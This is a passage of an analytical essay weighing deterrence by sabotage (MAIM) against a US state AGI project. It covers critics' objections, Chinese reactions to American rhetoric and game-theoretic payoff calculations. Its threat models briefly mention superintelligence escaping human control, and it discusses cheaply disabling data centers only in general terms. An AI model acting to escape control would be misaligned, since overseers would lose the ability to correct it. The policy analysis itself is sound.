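Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, missiles in the air, but Peter Wildeford and Delaney found no equivalent for AI in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The United States might add computing power and enlarge its training runs gradually, and no single step would look worth a war. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND had raised a similar objection in March 2025. They warned, in a passage repeated in Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

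Hendrycks and Khoja answered these critics in September 2025. They said governments could draw a usable line at a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. They also argued that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Governments can explain their positions in continuing talks, and if talks fail, a small act of sabotage can show that a limit is near.

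David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections could support an earlier threshold if necessary. But even a slow recursion may have no clear beginning. By February 2025, insiders at leading labs were telling the security consultancy Gladstone AI that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code. A rival would have to decide at what point between that and full automation the other side had gone too far.

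The reply also contains a concession that complicates using MAIM to argue against the commission's proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threat to attack at a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not influence anyone's behavior, but the commission asked for AGI. By their standard, such a project would cross the line only when it began to automate AI research completely, not merely by existing.

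Jason Ross Arnold's central argument in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that even a clear line is of little use to a government that can't see whether its rival has crossed it. Spies can count chips and data centers, but progress may come from new algorithms or more efficient ways of learning from data. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American policymakers. A government that misses such an advance might respond too late. A false alarm is just as possible. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and recommend an attack.

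Arnold also described how fear of an attack could lead a country to strike first. If each side thinks the other is about to attack its data centers, waiting looks foolish to both. Spying to monitor a rival closely resembles spying to steal from it, so monitoring could make the situation worse.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this but say that it applies to the race to superintelligence in general. They argue that poor visibility would push governments toward hasty attacks even if MAIM had never been proposed, and that inspections and agreed signals would at least reduce the danger. This is a reasonable defense of their proposal if two distrustful governments would accept the inspections, but it doesn't help the case for a state project. If rivals can't tell a harmless program from a dangerous one, they are likely to assume that a program whose sponsors openly compare it to the atomic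 bomb is dangerous.

### Whether sabotage would work

Other objections challenge the prediction of sabotage itself, because a government may not attack if it doubts that an attack would achieve much. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets inside the other without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that companies can rebuild data centers or move a training run elsewhere. Developers may also learn to spread training over many smaller sites, which would leave no obvious place to strike.

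Hendrycks and Khoja respond that leading AI work still needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large buildings that are hard to put underground. Security at most labs is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough that a powerful state could hold them up for months or years. Harris and Harris (2025), who would rather this were false, offer some support for it in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report for Gladstone AI, which works on national security. They toured a working data center with former special forces operators. One operator judged that an attack costing less than $30,000 could put a $2 billion site out of action, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. According to another assessment in the report, simple and cheap additions could block the least expensive version of the attack.

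Showing that a single site can be attacked cheaply does not answer Mazarr's point about hundreds of sites. A state project's exposure to sabotage therefore depends on how it is organized. A single compound would be close to an ideal target. A program of contracts with several companies, which is closer to what the commission proposed, would be harder to stop all at once, but its many sites and suppliers would also give a saboteur more ways in.

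The RAND authors also doubted that threats would deter anyone, because a country that gives up its project loses much the same thing as one that presses on and is attacked, so it may as well press on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can still steer a determined racer away from its most dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignores every warning, other governments at least learn what it intends. This is a more modest claim than the paper's, which is that the prospect of sabotage would keep anyone from making the attempt.

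The victim of sabotage might also retaliate. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be worse. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also note that firing missiles at data centers, unlike training AI, is not a normal thing for a country to do. Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will change once officials understand the stakes, and they observe that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They expect governments to start with small acts and escalate gradually, which would leave time for negotiation. But that works only if the country under attack correctly interprets the intent behind each step during what it may regard as a national emergency.

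Mazarr later questioned whether the moment of decision would ever come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small advances, at different times in different fields, and each to take years to turn into military or economic strength. No single advance would then let one country subdue the other or be worth a war to prevent. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese officials don't see a strategic defeat approaching. His argument is a serious objection to the prediction of sabotage, at least for now. It is also an objection to the crash program, since a country that can't win a decisive advantage has less reason to rush for one. Mazarr allows that perceptions matter as much as facts, and that either government might act rashly if it believed in a sudden leap.

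Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that the dynamics of MAIM will play out, a figure he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He sees about a 70 percent chance that China will expect a near-total loss of power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Such a loss would mean either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. If China does expect that, he sees a 60 percent chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If those attacks come, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

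On the same figures, the danger from a project looks larger than 25 percent. The chance that China both has that expectation and attacks is 42 percent, and in two fifths of those cases, or about 17 percent overall, the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, which he treats as roughly independent of each other, and they could easily be far off. Still, they show that someone can doubt that MAIM would bring stability and also think a damaging Chinese attack is almost as likely as not.

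### A project built to withstand attack

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, take the threat of sabotage as seriously as Hendrycks does but draw nearly the opposite lesson. After spending a year studying how a national superintelligence project might work and interviewing more than 100 specialists, they concluded that the United States should protect its projects from the start. They wrote that security can't be added later, because data centers take years to plan and many of their parts come from China. A national project would need a new, secure data center and American sources for critical components.

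They admit that no site can be impenetrable, but they want to make attacks difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and credibly threaten to retaliate. Attribution is a weak point in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it, but a government will be more willing to attack if it expects to remain anonymous. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar alternative, in which Washington hardens its projects and commits to massive retaliation. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

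Protecting a project from sabotage would use up time that a crash program is meant to save. By Gladstone's own account, moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Until then, a project would have to use equipment that its owners could not fully trust, or wait while China caught up. A partly protected project might be the most tempting target, since a rival would know that its opportunity for sabotage was closing.

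The Harrises also want to tie the project from the beginning to operations that disrupt similar efforts by adversaries, and they say it could give the United States a "possibly permanent" advantage. In the published report, part of the account of what the project's AI would do to rivals is blacked out. A Chinese analyst could learn from the report that Americans were considering a fortified project with an offensive purpose, but would have to guess at the redacted details. In security dilemma terms, the fortifications are defensive, but a rival has to plan for the work they would protect.

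Researchers at RAND also recommend hardening, but as part of a different kind of policy. Mazarr proposes that Washington and Beijing pledge not to attack each other's AI, while each disperses and protects its own systems so that an attack would accomplish little. He points out that nuclear peace rested on the ability to survive a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes routine. Hendrycks and Khoja had already answered that MAIM was never meant to copy nuclear retaliation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise propose making the AI industry more resilient to deter conflict, and they treat an all-out race for AGI as a serious danger to American security. How a rival interprets a well-protected data center would depend partly on whether its owner had also announced a plan for dominance.

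### Whether it was wise to publish the doctrine

A threat deters only people who know about it, so a doctrine of sabotage has to be public in some form. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to signal what they would attack and how far they would go. Rehman and his RAND colleagues called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say those words describe the bid for dominance. They think such a bid can count as an act of war, and they say that sabotage in response is self-defense.

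Readers in Beijing may not feel defended by the doctrine, because it applies to both countries and so also advises Washington to get better at disabling Chinese projects. If a former head of a large Chinese technology company had published the same advice about American data centers, people in Washington would probably have called it a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja can fairly say that intelligence agencies prepare such operations anyway, but the paper went further by describing them as a normal and even desirable part of relations between the two countries.

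*Superintelligence Strategy* could have caused less alarm by saying more clearly whether it was predicting sabotage or recommending it. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell, and Delaney later concluded that it was doing both. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* was clearer. In it, Varun Krovi, the fund's executive director, said that the paper was "not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action".

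If the commission's recommendation alarmed Beijing, this paper may have done so too. Private citizens wrote it, which could make it less alarming than a recommendation from an official body. But it discusses how to stop work in another country, while the commission proposed spending money at home. The exchange between its authors and their critics cites no Chinese official who reacted to the paper, so the claim that it provoked Beijing is an inference, as is the same claim about the commission.

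Opponents of a state project also disagree about whether public debate should draw China's attention to AGI. Benjamin Todd advised Americans to stay quiet and hope that China's leaders remain uninterested in it. Delaney's list of steps for people who prefer MAIM to an American race includes making China more aware of the risks of such a race and more concerned about them. Deterrence by sabotage requires a Chinese government that watches closely and takes superintelligence seriously, but such a government might also decide to build its own.

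## The case that the race exists whatever Americans say

Supporters of a state AGI project think Beijing has already decided to race, so what Americans say matters little. They argue that China wants to lead in AI for its own reasons, that American companies are already racing in public, that Beijing reacts to what AI can do rather than to speeches, and that China would not hold back if America did.

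All four could be true and the critics could still be right. Suppose China would build AGI in 2034 if Americans kept quiet, and in 2032 if they demanded a crash program. There would be a race either way, but the demand would bring China's AGI forward by two years. Defenders therefore have to show that such a demand would not make China race harder.

### What the commissioners said

Jacob Helberg said that China is racing to AGI. According to Tong, he also argued from history that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. That would give the United States a reason to want AGI first whether or not China is trying to build it, and a Chinese official who accepted this argument would want China to be first.

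Michael Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that he proposed the project because he thought everyone was heading toward AGI and the United States had to get there first. When he proposed it, he told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 made this look like good advice. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged the risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, was more worried about the United States being "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead" than about light regulation.

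Kuiken's advice is a fair answer to Garrison Lovely's complaint that the commission had no evidence that China was racing, because proof of a secret program might arrive too late to be useful. On this view, the United States would waste some money if Congress acted and the commission was wrong about China, but it could lose its lead for good if Congress did nothing and the commission was right.

But Chinese planners could follow Kuiken's rule too. If they assumed the worst about American progress without waiting for their spies to confirm it, they would start their own crash program, and the commission's recommendation would make that assumption easier. The rule also never gives its followers a reason to stop racing, because they will discount any intelligence report that China is not racing.

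The commission did call the two countries "neck and neck", in a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. But it was describing critical technologies in general, where the leader varied from one technology to another, and the comparison doesn't show that China was trying to build AGI.

### Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project

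Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much fuller case in *Situational Awareness*, his long essay of June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000.

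Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in military technology at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of such progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead would probably defeat nuclear deterrence as well. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

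In another chapter, *The Project*, he predicts that the government will be running the American effort by 2027 or 2028. He compares the change to the spring of 2020, when officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country within weeks. He thinks a few more leaps in AI and a frightening demonstration or two would have a similar effect. The government might then bring the companies together in a joint venture and deal with them much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, but he doesn't expect it to nationalize them outright.

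He thinks companies can't be left in charge because they cannot keep out Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and because competition gives them a reason to rush through the most dangerous stage. He also thinks no chief executive should have sole command of what would be the most powerful weapon in existence. He is confident that the alternatives to government control are worse, but not that the government would do the job well.

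Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive", meaning he predicts a government project whether or not it is a good idea. If the project is inevitable, nobody can blame him for causing it. But he adds that its timing and quality are still undecided. He says an earlier start would be better because securing the labs and organizing the work takes years, and he presumably hoped his essay would help.

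This undercuts the defense that words make no difference. If an essay can hasten a decision in Washington, defenders need to explain why it couldn't hasten one in Beijing. They could say that Congress responds to public argument and the Chinese leadership doesn't. Even so, a successful call would produce a US project, and Beijing would respond to that.

Some also doubt that a project is inevitable. In a comment on Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a short presentation of *Superintelligence Strategy*, one reader complained that both that paper and *Situational Awareness* presented what they advocated as inevitable, as if trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected a security response,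 but the government loosened export controls and companies struck commercial deals. If Washington still has a choice, the people urging it to act share responsibility for how China reacts.

### China's own reasons

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI", and advised Americans to plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He did not say that China was already making one, so his account of China at the time was close to the critics'. Unlike them, he thought China would wake up to AGI whatever Americans said.

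Some Chinese work on AGI is older than the American calls. The national AI plan dates from 2017, and CSET traces the approach now on trial in Wuhan to a 2021 proposal by AI scientists in Beijing. Another CSET study describes BIGAI, a Beijing institute that is trying to build AGI without the giant language models that American companies favor. The institute recruited some 30 top scientists from leading American and British universities. Two American technologists told The Washington Times (2025) that Chinese officials offered them $30 million in 2018 for a fifth of their company, which was working on brain-inspired AI. None of this can be a response to the commission, but it is also tiny compared with the Manhattan Project.

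Several analysts have since said that China is running something like its own Manhattan Project, though they mean different things by it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote in April 2025 that the race to superintelligence was "already on", citing signs such as DeepSeek reportedly collecting some employees' passports to stop them from traveling abroad. William Hannas of CSET told The Washington Times that 30 to 40 percent of the Chinese government's AGI spending may go to alternatives to large language models. He based that estimate on the number of funding items he had seen, and said that nobody knows the totals.

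That September, Burnham and Fixler (2025) argued in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that China was applying the real lessons of the bomb project to AI. They took those lessons to be attracting talent and funding research steadily for decades, and thought Americans who remembered the project as a mad dash had misunderstood it. In their account, China is a formidable competitor but isn't running a crash program.

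The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) describes a system closer to what the commissioners feared, in which the government mobilizes state institutions, elite labs and companies together, both to make breakthroughs and to spread AI through the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds instead that while Americans fixate on AGI, Chinese developers compete along other lines, partly because they lack computing power.

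The timing of the evidence limits what these accounts can prove. Johnson's main evidence is a ministry meeting in June 2025 and a plan that China's cabinet released that August. By then the commission had made its recommendation and President Trump had made AI dominance a national goal. A Chinese program that grew in 2025 might have grown anyway, or American rhetoric might have contributed to its growth. Evidence from before November 2024 is much more useful to defenders of this view, but there is less of it.

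To refute the critics, defenders would have to show that China is already trying about as hard as it can. The Harrises come closest to saying so. They concede that an American project would invite China to speed up, but reply that China is arguably doing so anyway and that it's "not clear" the Communist Party could push much harder.

Aschenbrenner's description of China suggests that it could speed up if alarmed. He argued that China could make good enough chips, steal the algorithms and outbuild the United States in power plants, since it had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the whole American grid has. He thought China's position could be very different once the Party mobilized. If he is right, an alarmed leadership could draw on a great deal of unused capacity. Defenders might answer that China is too short of advanced chips to speed up, however alarmed it gets.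 That would answer the critics well, but it would also make China a less urgent reason for a crash program.

### What the companies already reveal

American companies were openly pursuing AGI well before the commission proposed that the government do it. The historian Adam Tooze made this point to Chinese readers in Caixin's *No, the AI race is not a modern "Manhattan Project"* (2026), writing that AI came out of the private sector, from the mix of technology and commerce behind search engines and advertising. The companies' spending was also public. According to the Harrises, analysts expected the biggest data center companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

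Chinese intelligence may know much more about American AI labs than the public does. The Harrises believe that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. They also think China is just as likely to sabotage private labs as it is to sabotage a national project. If they are right, the government could take over the work without giving China much new information or a new reason for sabotage.

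American officials have become equally open. Fortune (2025) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the country was at the start of "a new Manhattan Project", and according to Axios, Trump declared in July 2025 that America would win the AI race. After that, Beijing would have learned little from another advisory commission's recommendation. But defenders can't cite these statements as evidence of a race that would exist whatever Americans said, because the statements are themselves American rhetoric about the race.

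The companies' openness would defeat the critics' argument only if Beijing learned nothing new from government sponsorship, but it would learn something about the project's purpose. A company that sells chatbots wants customers, while Aschenbrenner says the project he has in mind would be "integrally a defense project". Chinese officials would learn less from a call for such a project if they already assumed that American AI companies work for the Pentagon. They might, but defenders of these calls would need evidence that they do.

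Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors agree that the companies are racing, and say that corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. They still oppose a state project. They think the risk that either side could lose catastrophically is a reason for governments to deter each other from finishing the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that racers and deterrers both want to slow their rival, but racers also speed up their own work, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides.

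Hendrycks also thinks a state project would be bad at racing. Many researchers in American labs have family in rival countries, many others would not get a security clearance, and protecting the project's secrets from a superpower would take time and money away from the research. He and his co-authors still want the United States to compete in other ways, by making more of its own chips and adopting AI in its armed forces.

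Mark Beall (2025) of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, made a similar distinction between two races when he testified to the House committee on China in June 2025. One is for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, and he wanted the United States to dominate it. The other is toward superintelligence, and he said it could not be won, "only survived". Beall accepts that the United States and China are racing, yet he proposed a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence and perhaps a treaty. Defenders who point to the commercial race have not shown that the United States should also try to win the race to superintelligence.

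### Capabilities and speeches

Aschenbrenner expected China to take AGI seriously because the Party would see each year's leap in AI's abilities, the automation of software engineering, companies worth $10 trillion and data centers costing $1 trillion. He expected the same developments to persuade Washington. On this account, a commission's recommendation has a trivial effect compared with the technology itself, and staying quiet about AGI while building it in plain view would not keep China from noticing.

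Chinese policy does respond to American actions. In DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the latest five-year plan, the consultant Kendra Schaefer attributes China's push to use its computing power more efficiently to American chip controls. But defenders of the view that the race exists whatever Americans say would also have to show that talk affects neither when Beijing reacts nor how it interprets American actions. A large American data center could be a business investment or the start of a bid for military dominance, and Chinese analysts will probably consider what Americans say about it when deciding which it is.

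The Harrises' own evidence complicates this case. They note that within days of the announcement of Stargate, a private American data center venture, China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, worth about $275 billion at Chinese prices. They think this could be the first decisive move toward a national superintelligence strategy. If China was responding to Stargate, it was reacting to an announcement, since the American data centers were mostly still plans. If it had been preparing the investment for months, which seems more likely for such a large sum, the investment supports the claim that China has its own reasons, but then it wasn't an answer to an American move.

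The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) describes a system that China launched in December 2025, a month after Trump unveiled the Genesis Mission, the federal AI science program. The system was already in large-scale use, so engineers must have started on it before Trump's announcement, though officials could have chosen the launch date in response to the American program. The system was built for scientific research, a more limited goal than AGI.

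### Whether China would return American restraint

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty to restrain AI development would collapse because each side would have too much to gain by cheating. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, enough for devastating retaliation even if the other secretly built some more. If both had disarmed completely, the first to rebuild could have dominated the other. He argues that an AI treaty would resemble complete disarmament, since a country that broke it and got a few months ahead might win outright.

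The Harrises add that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia on superintelligence seriously. They cite Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's reluctance even to discuss its nuclear buildup. They also say reliable ways to check compliance through the chips are years away. Beall's testimony two months later shows that not everyone shared this view, though he too said any deal would depend on verification.

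Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, doubts that either side could stop racing. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a conversation with Christopher Chivvis of the Carnegie Endowment, he said the race is so built into competition between the two states and between very rich companies that it would be hard to end, even for someone who believed it was a self-fulfilling prophecy of disaster. He put the chance of a slowdown under Trump at zero.

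These are serious objections to a treaty or a pause, but most of them don't apply to the advice of critics such as Benjamin Todd, which is to stop calling for a state project. That could be worthwhile even if China did not reciprocate. American companies would carry on as before, and in November 2025 Kahl described them as about six months ahead in models and probably years ahead in chips. He estimated that the United States or its companies ran about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, and China about 15 percent.

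Silence would harm the United States only if the country needed a state project and could not get one without public advocacy. That is plausible, since Congress rarely spends large sums that nobody has asked for. Schriver's fear of complacency is partly a fear that nobody will ask. But then the defense of calling for a project depends on the project's merits, including whether it would gain more time for the United States than for China.

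People who claim that China would race regardless are describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, and Katzke and Futerman are wrong to see a trust dilemma, American restraint would not persuade China to stop. But in the simple version of the game each player can only race or hold back, while real governments can also race harder. If Chinese leaders who were already competing for economic growth became frightened enough, they might move all the best chips from consumer services into one national project.

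## Whether words alone can change Beijing's choice

Even if China could try much harder to build AGI, its leaders would need a reason to do so. An American call for a state project could give them one only by changing what they believe, for example about how likely Washington is to race or how badly China would fare if it came second.

### How defensive moves come to look like threats

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the standard account of how states misread each other, Robert Jervis argued that misreading makes the rivalry in a security dilemma worse. Leaders know their own weapons are for defense and assume everyone else knows it too. When a rival arms in response, they can't see what it had to fear, so they conclude it is planning to attack. The rival's leaders reason the same way. Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-speaking American psychologist, noticed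 this on a visit to the Soviet Union, and in 1961 he called the Soviet picture of America "a mirror image" of the American picture of the Soviets. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, finds the same pattern in how Washington and Beijing describe each other.

Jervis stressed, as the NonZero Newsletter notes, that states can end up in a spiral even if they see each other clearly, because a government can't be sure that a rival that is peaceful today will stay peaceful. He also recognized that some rivals are aggressors and that restraint encourages them. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages and showing resolve, but the same steps can make an insecure state more dangerous.

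The commissioners treat China as greedy, while most of their critics treat it as insecure or not yet paying attention. A Chinese analyst who reads the commission's recommendation likewise has to judge whether the Americans are greedy or insecure. The text gives little evidence either way, because it proposes racing for AGI without explaining what the winner would do with it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

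Jervis was writing mainly about arms, whereas a recommendation is only words. Governments often have reasons to mislead each other, so they discount statements that a government could make just as easily if it were bluffing. Scholars call such statements cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that a government would be unwilling to take unless it meant what it was signaling. For example, a president's promise to defend an ally is more believable if the president also stations 20,000 troops there.

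Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong distinguishes four kinds of cost in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). A government can sink a cost immediately, for example by mobilizing an army. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public threat, so that it bears a cost only if it backs down. It can commit itself to costs spread over many years (installment costs). Or it can take on a cost up front that it can later recoup by following through (a reducible cost). In Quek's experiments, all four made signals more credible when the cost was high, and reducible costs did so even when it was low.

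The commission's recommendation was cheap talk, because it committed nobody to spending money and Congress could ignore it without losing anything. Carrying it out would be a costly signal. The multiyear contracts the commission wanted would be an installment cost, and a giant data center would be a reducible cost, since its owner recovers the money only by using it.

Words alone are easiest to dismiss when the speaker is trying to influence the listener. The commissioners were addressing Congress and had no obvious reason to bluff Beijing. A Chinese analyst who reads their proposal has more reason to doubt that Congress will adopt it than to suspect a bluff.

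Costly signals can also fail. In Quek's 2016 experiment, players with strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but their opponents didn't back down as they expected. Quek and Dan Altman later reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear case of a state wasting money just to prove its resolve. They argue that states would rather spend on things that help them win. Beijing therefore has good reason to give more weight to what Washington builds and pays for than to what its advisers recommend.

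### How Beijing sees the commission

Chinese officials have dismissed the commission for years. After its 2017 report, a foreign ministry spokesman said the group had "long-held and deeply rooted biases" and that it would be sad if officials in either country based policy on its conclusions (Bi 2017, *China Calls U.S. Report On Trade Ties 'Irresponsible'*). In 2025 the ministry said the commission had no credibility and that its reports were false information, the Shanghai news site Guancha reported. The ministry's Hong Kong office also accused the commission of smearing the city (Chen and Ma, *Beijing slams US report ‘smearing’ Hong Kong business environment, achievements*).

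In July 2026, members of the commission made their first official visit to China since 2019. Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, by then the chair and vice chair, led the group. In a press release, *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), the commission said its members met Chinese officials and think tanks and discussed AI, among other subjects. But they didn't get many of the meetings they wanted, including some with leading technology companies. Kuiken called this "itself a data point".

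Razdan (2026), *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*, reported in the South China Morning Post the next day that the companies had snubbed the visitors. The Chinese government was more welcoming. According to Guancha, its embassy in Washington hoped the trip would give the Americans a more balanced view of China. Reuters covered the commission in August, but that story was about its new report on Chinese data policy. Guancha dismissed the report as hype the next day and repeated Kuiken's complaint.

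Guancha's *时隔7年访华，美反华机构竟抱怨* (2026), whose headline calls the commission an anti-China body, quoted two analysts on why the companies stayed away. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, said the Chinese side sees the commission as a participant in policymaking, not a neutral fact-finder. David Zhang of the research firm Trivium China said anything an executive told the commissioners could appear in their annual report and become the reason for the next restrictions.

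These remarks suggest that the commission has more influence than the foreign ministry admits, because executives would have little reason to avoid a group whose reports had no effect in Washington. Chinese officials can think the commission is biased and still treat its recommendations as an early sign of what Congress may do.

Even so, its AGI proposal seems to have made little impression. Guancha's summary of the commission's record mentioned only one recommendation from the 2024 report, which was to end China's normal trade status. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (Wang, 2026), a short illustrated item on the Chinese site China Economic Net, mentioned only the 2025 report and its call for tighter export controls and more sanctions. These are press items, not intelligence assessments, but if the AGI recommendation had caused much alarm, one might expect it to come up in coverage of a trip that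 was partly about AI.

A recommendation should also change an analyst's mind less if it was predictable. Suppose the commission would recommend a crash program 90 percent of the time if Washington was about to launch one, and 75 percent of the time if it wasn't, because it takes a hard line on China anyway. With these invented numbers, an analyst who had put the chance of an American project at 50 percent should raise it only to about 55 percent. If a more cautious body would have made the recommendation 90 percent of the time if Washington was about to launch a program and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't, the analyst should raise it to 90 percent.

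### The trust dilemma in numbers

Whether a small change in belief matters depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma and illustrate it with the following payoffs for one side, where higher numbers are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

The paper's payoff table matches the description in the text only if the column player's payoff is listed first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, holding back would be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.

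If Chinese leaders are sure that the United States will hold back, they get 10 by doing the same and only 2 by racing. If they are sure it will race, they get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Usually they will be unsure. Let *p* be the probability they assign to the United States holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9, or about 11 percent.

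Suppose the Chinese leaders put *p* at 12 percent. Holding back is worth 1.2 and racing 1.12, so they hold back. If the commission then makes its recommendation, and it is as predictable as in the example above, *p* falls to about 10 percent. Holding back is now worth about 1.0 and racing 1.1, so China races even though Washington hasn't spent any money yet.

The example works only because *p* starts so close to the threshold for racing. A recommendation this predictable changes the decision only if *p* starts between 11 and 13 percent. Leaders who start at 50 percent would drop to about 45 and still hold back, and leaders who start at 5 percent are already racing.

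Rendall and colleagues are more worried about the combined effect of many such statements. If *p* starts at 1/2, it would take about a dozen statements to push it below 1/9, and each would have to be independent evidence. American officials and executives who talk about the race often repeat one another, so Beijing may learn little more from a dozen of their statements than from one.

American talk of dominance could also move the threshold for racing. Suppose it persuades Chinese leaders that holding back alone would be ruinous, which lowers the payoff for doing so from 0 to −10. They would then race unless they thought the chance of American restraint was above about 58 percent. Leaders who put that chance at 50 percent, and had been far from racing, would now race even though they expected the same of Washington as before. This is a stronger argument for the critics than the claim that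 a call reveals American plans. It also makes the wording of a call important, because a promise of permanent American superiority would do more harm than a dry request for contracts.

Claims about China can have a similar effect. When Jacob Helberg said that China was racing toward AGI, he also showed Chinese listeners that at least one member of an official American body expected them to race. They could reasonably infer that he and those who agreed would want America to race too.

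If racing while the US holds back is worth 12 to China instead of 2, the expected value of racing is 1 + 11*p*, which is more than the 10*p* from restraint whatever *p* is. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where neither a call to race nor a promise of restraint would change China's decision.

Katzke and Futerman reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race because they think superintelligence would be dangerous even for a country that built it alone. It could cause a war, escape control, or give a few people so much power that it destroyed the country's political system. If either government thinks building it alone is worth these risks, it will see a prisoner's dilemma. Readers can't use the paper's numbers to decide who is right, because Katzke and Futerman chose them to illustrate their argument.

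### When building looks safer than waiting

In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, outcomes it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would therefore build, despite a 10 percent chance of a disaster that threatens all of humanity.

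Chinese leaders could make the same calculation. If they also saw a 10 percent risk in building, they would build as soon as they thought the chance of an American superintelligence was above 10 percent. A call that raised their estimate from 9 to 11 percent would be enough. In the payoff table, by contrast, China races only if it thinks the chance that America will race is above 89 percent. Both examples come from the same paper, and their tipping points differ so much because they are based on different assumed costs and benefits.

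The percentage example also assumes that a country that builds first no longer has to worry about its rival. This might be true of a country that is about to win. But a Chinese program started in response to an American one would probably begin behind, and the Americans could still finish first or lose control of their own system.

If a Chinese program only halved the danger from the American one, China's tipping point would rise from 10 percent to about 18 percent. At that point, if China held back, it would face an 18 percent risk from the American project. If it built, it would face a 10 percent risk from its own program and, in the remaining 90 percent of cases, a 9 percent risk from the American one, which also comes to about 18 percent. If a Chinese program did nothing to reduce the American danger, China would have no reason to build, because building would only add a risk of its own.

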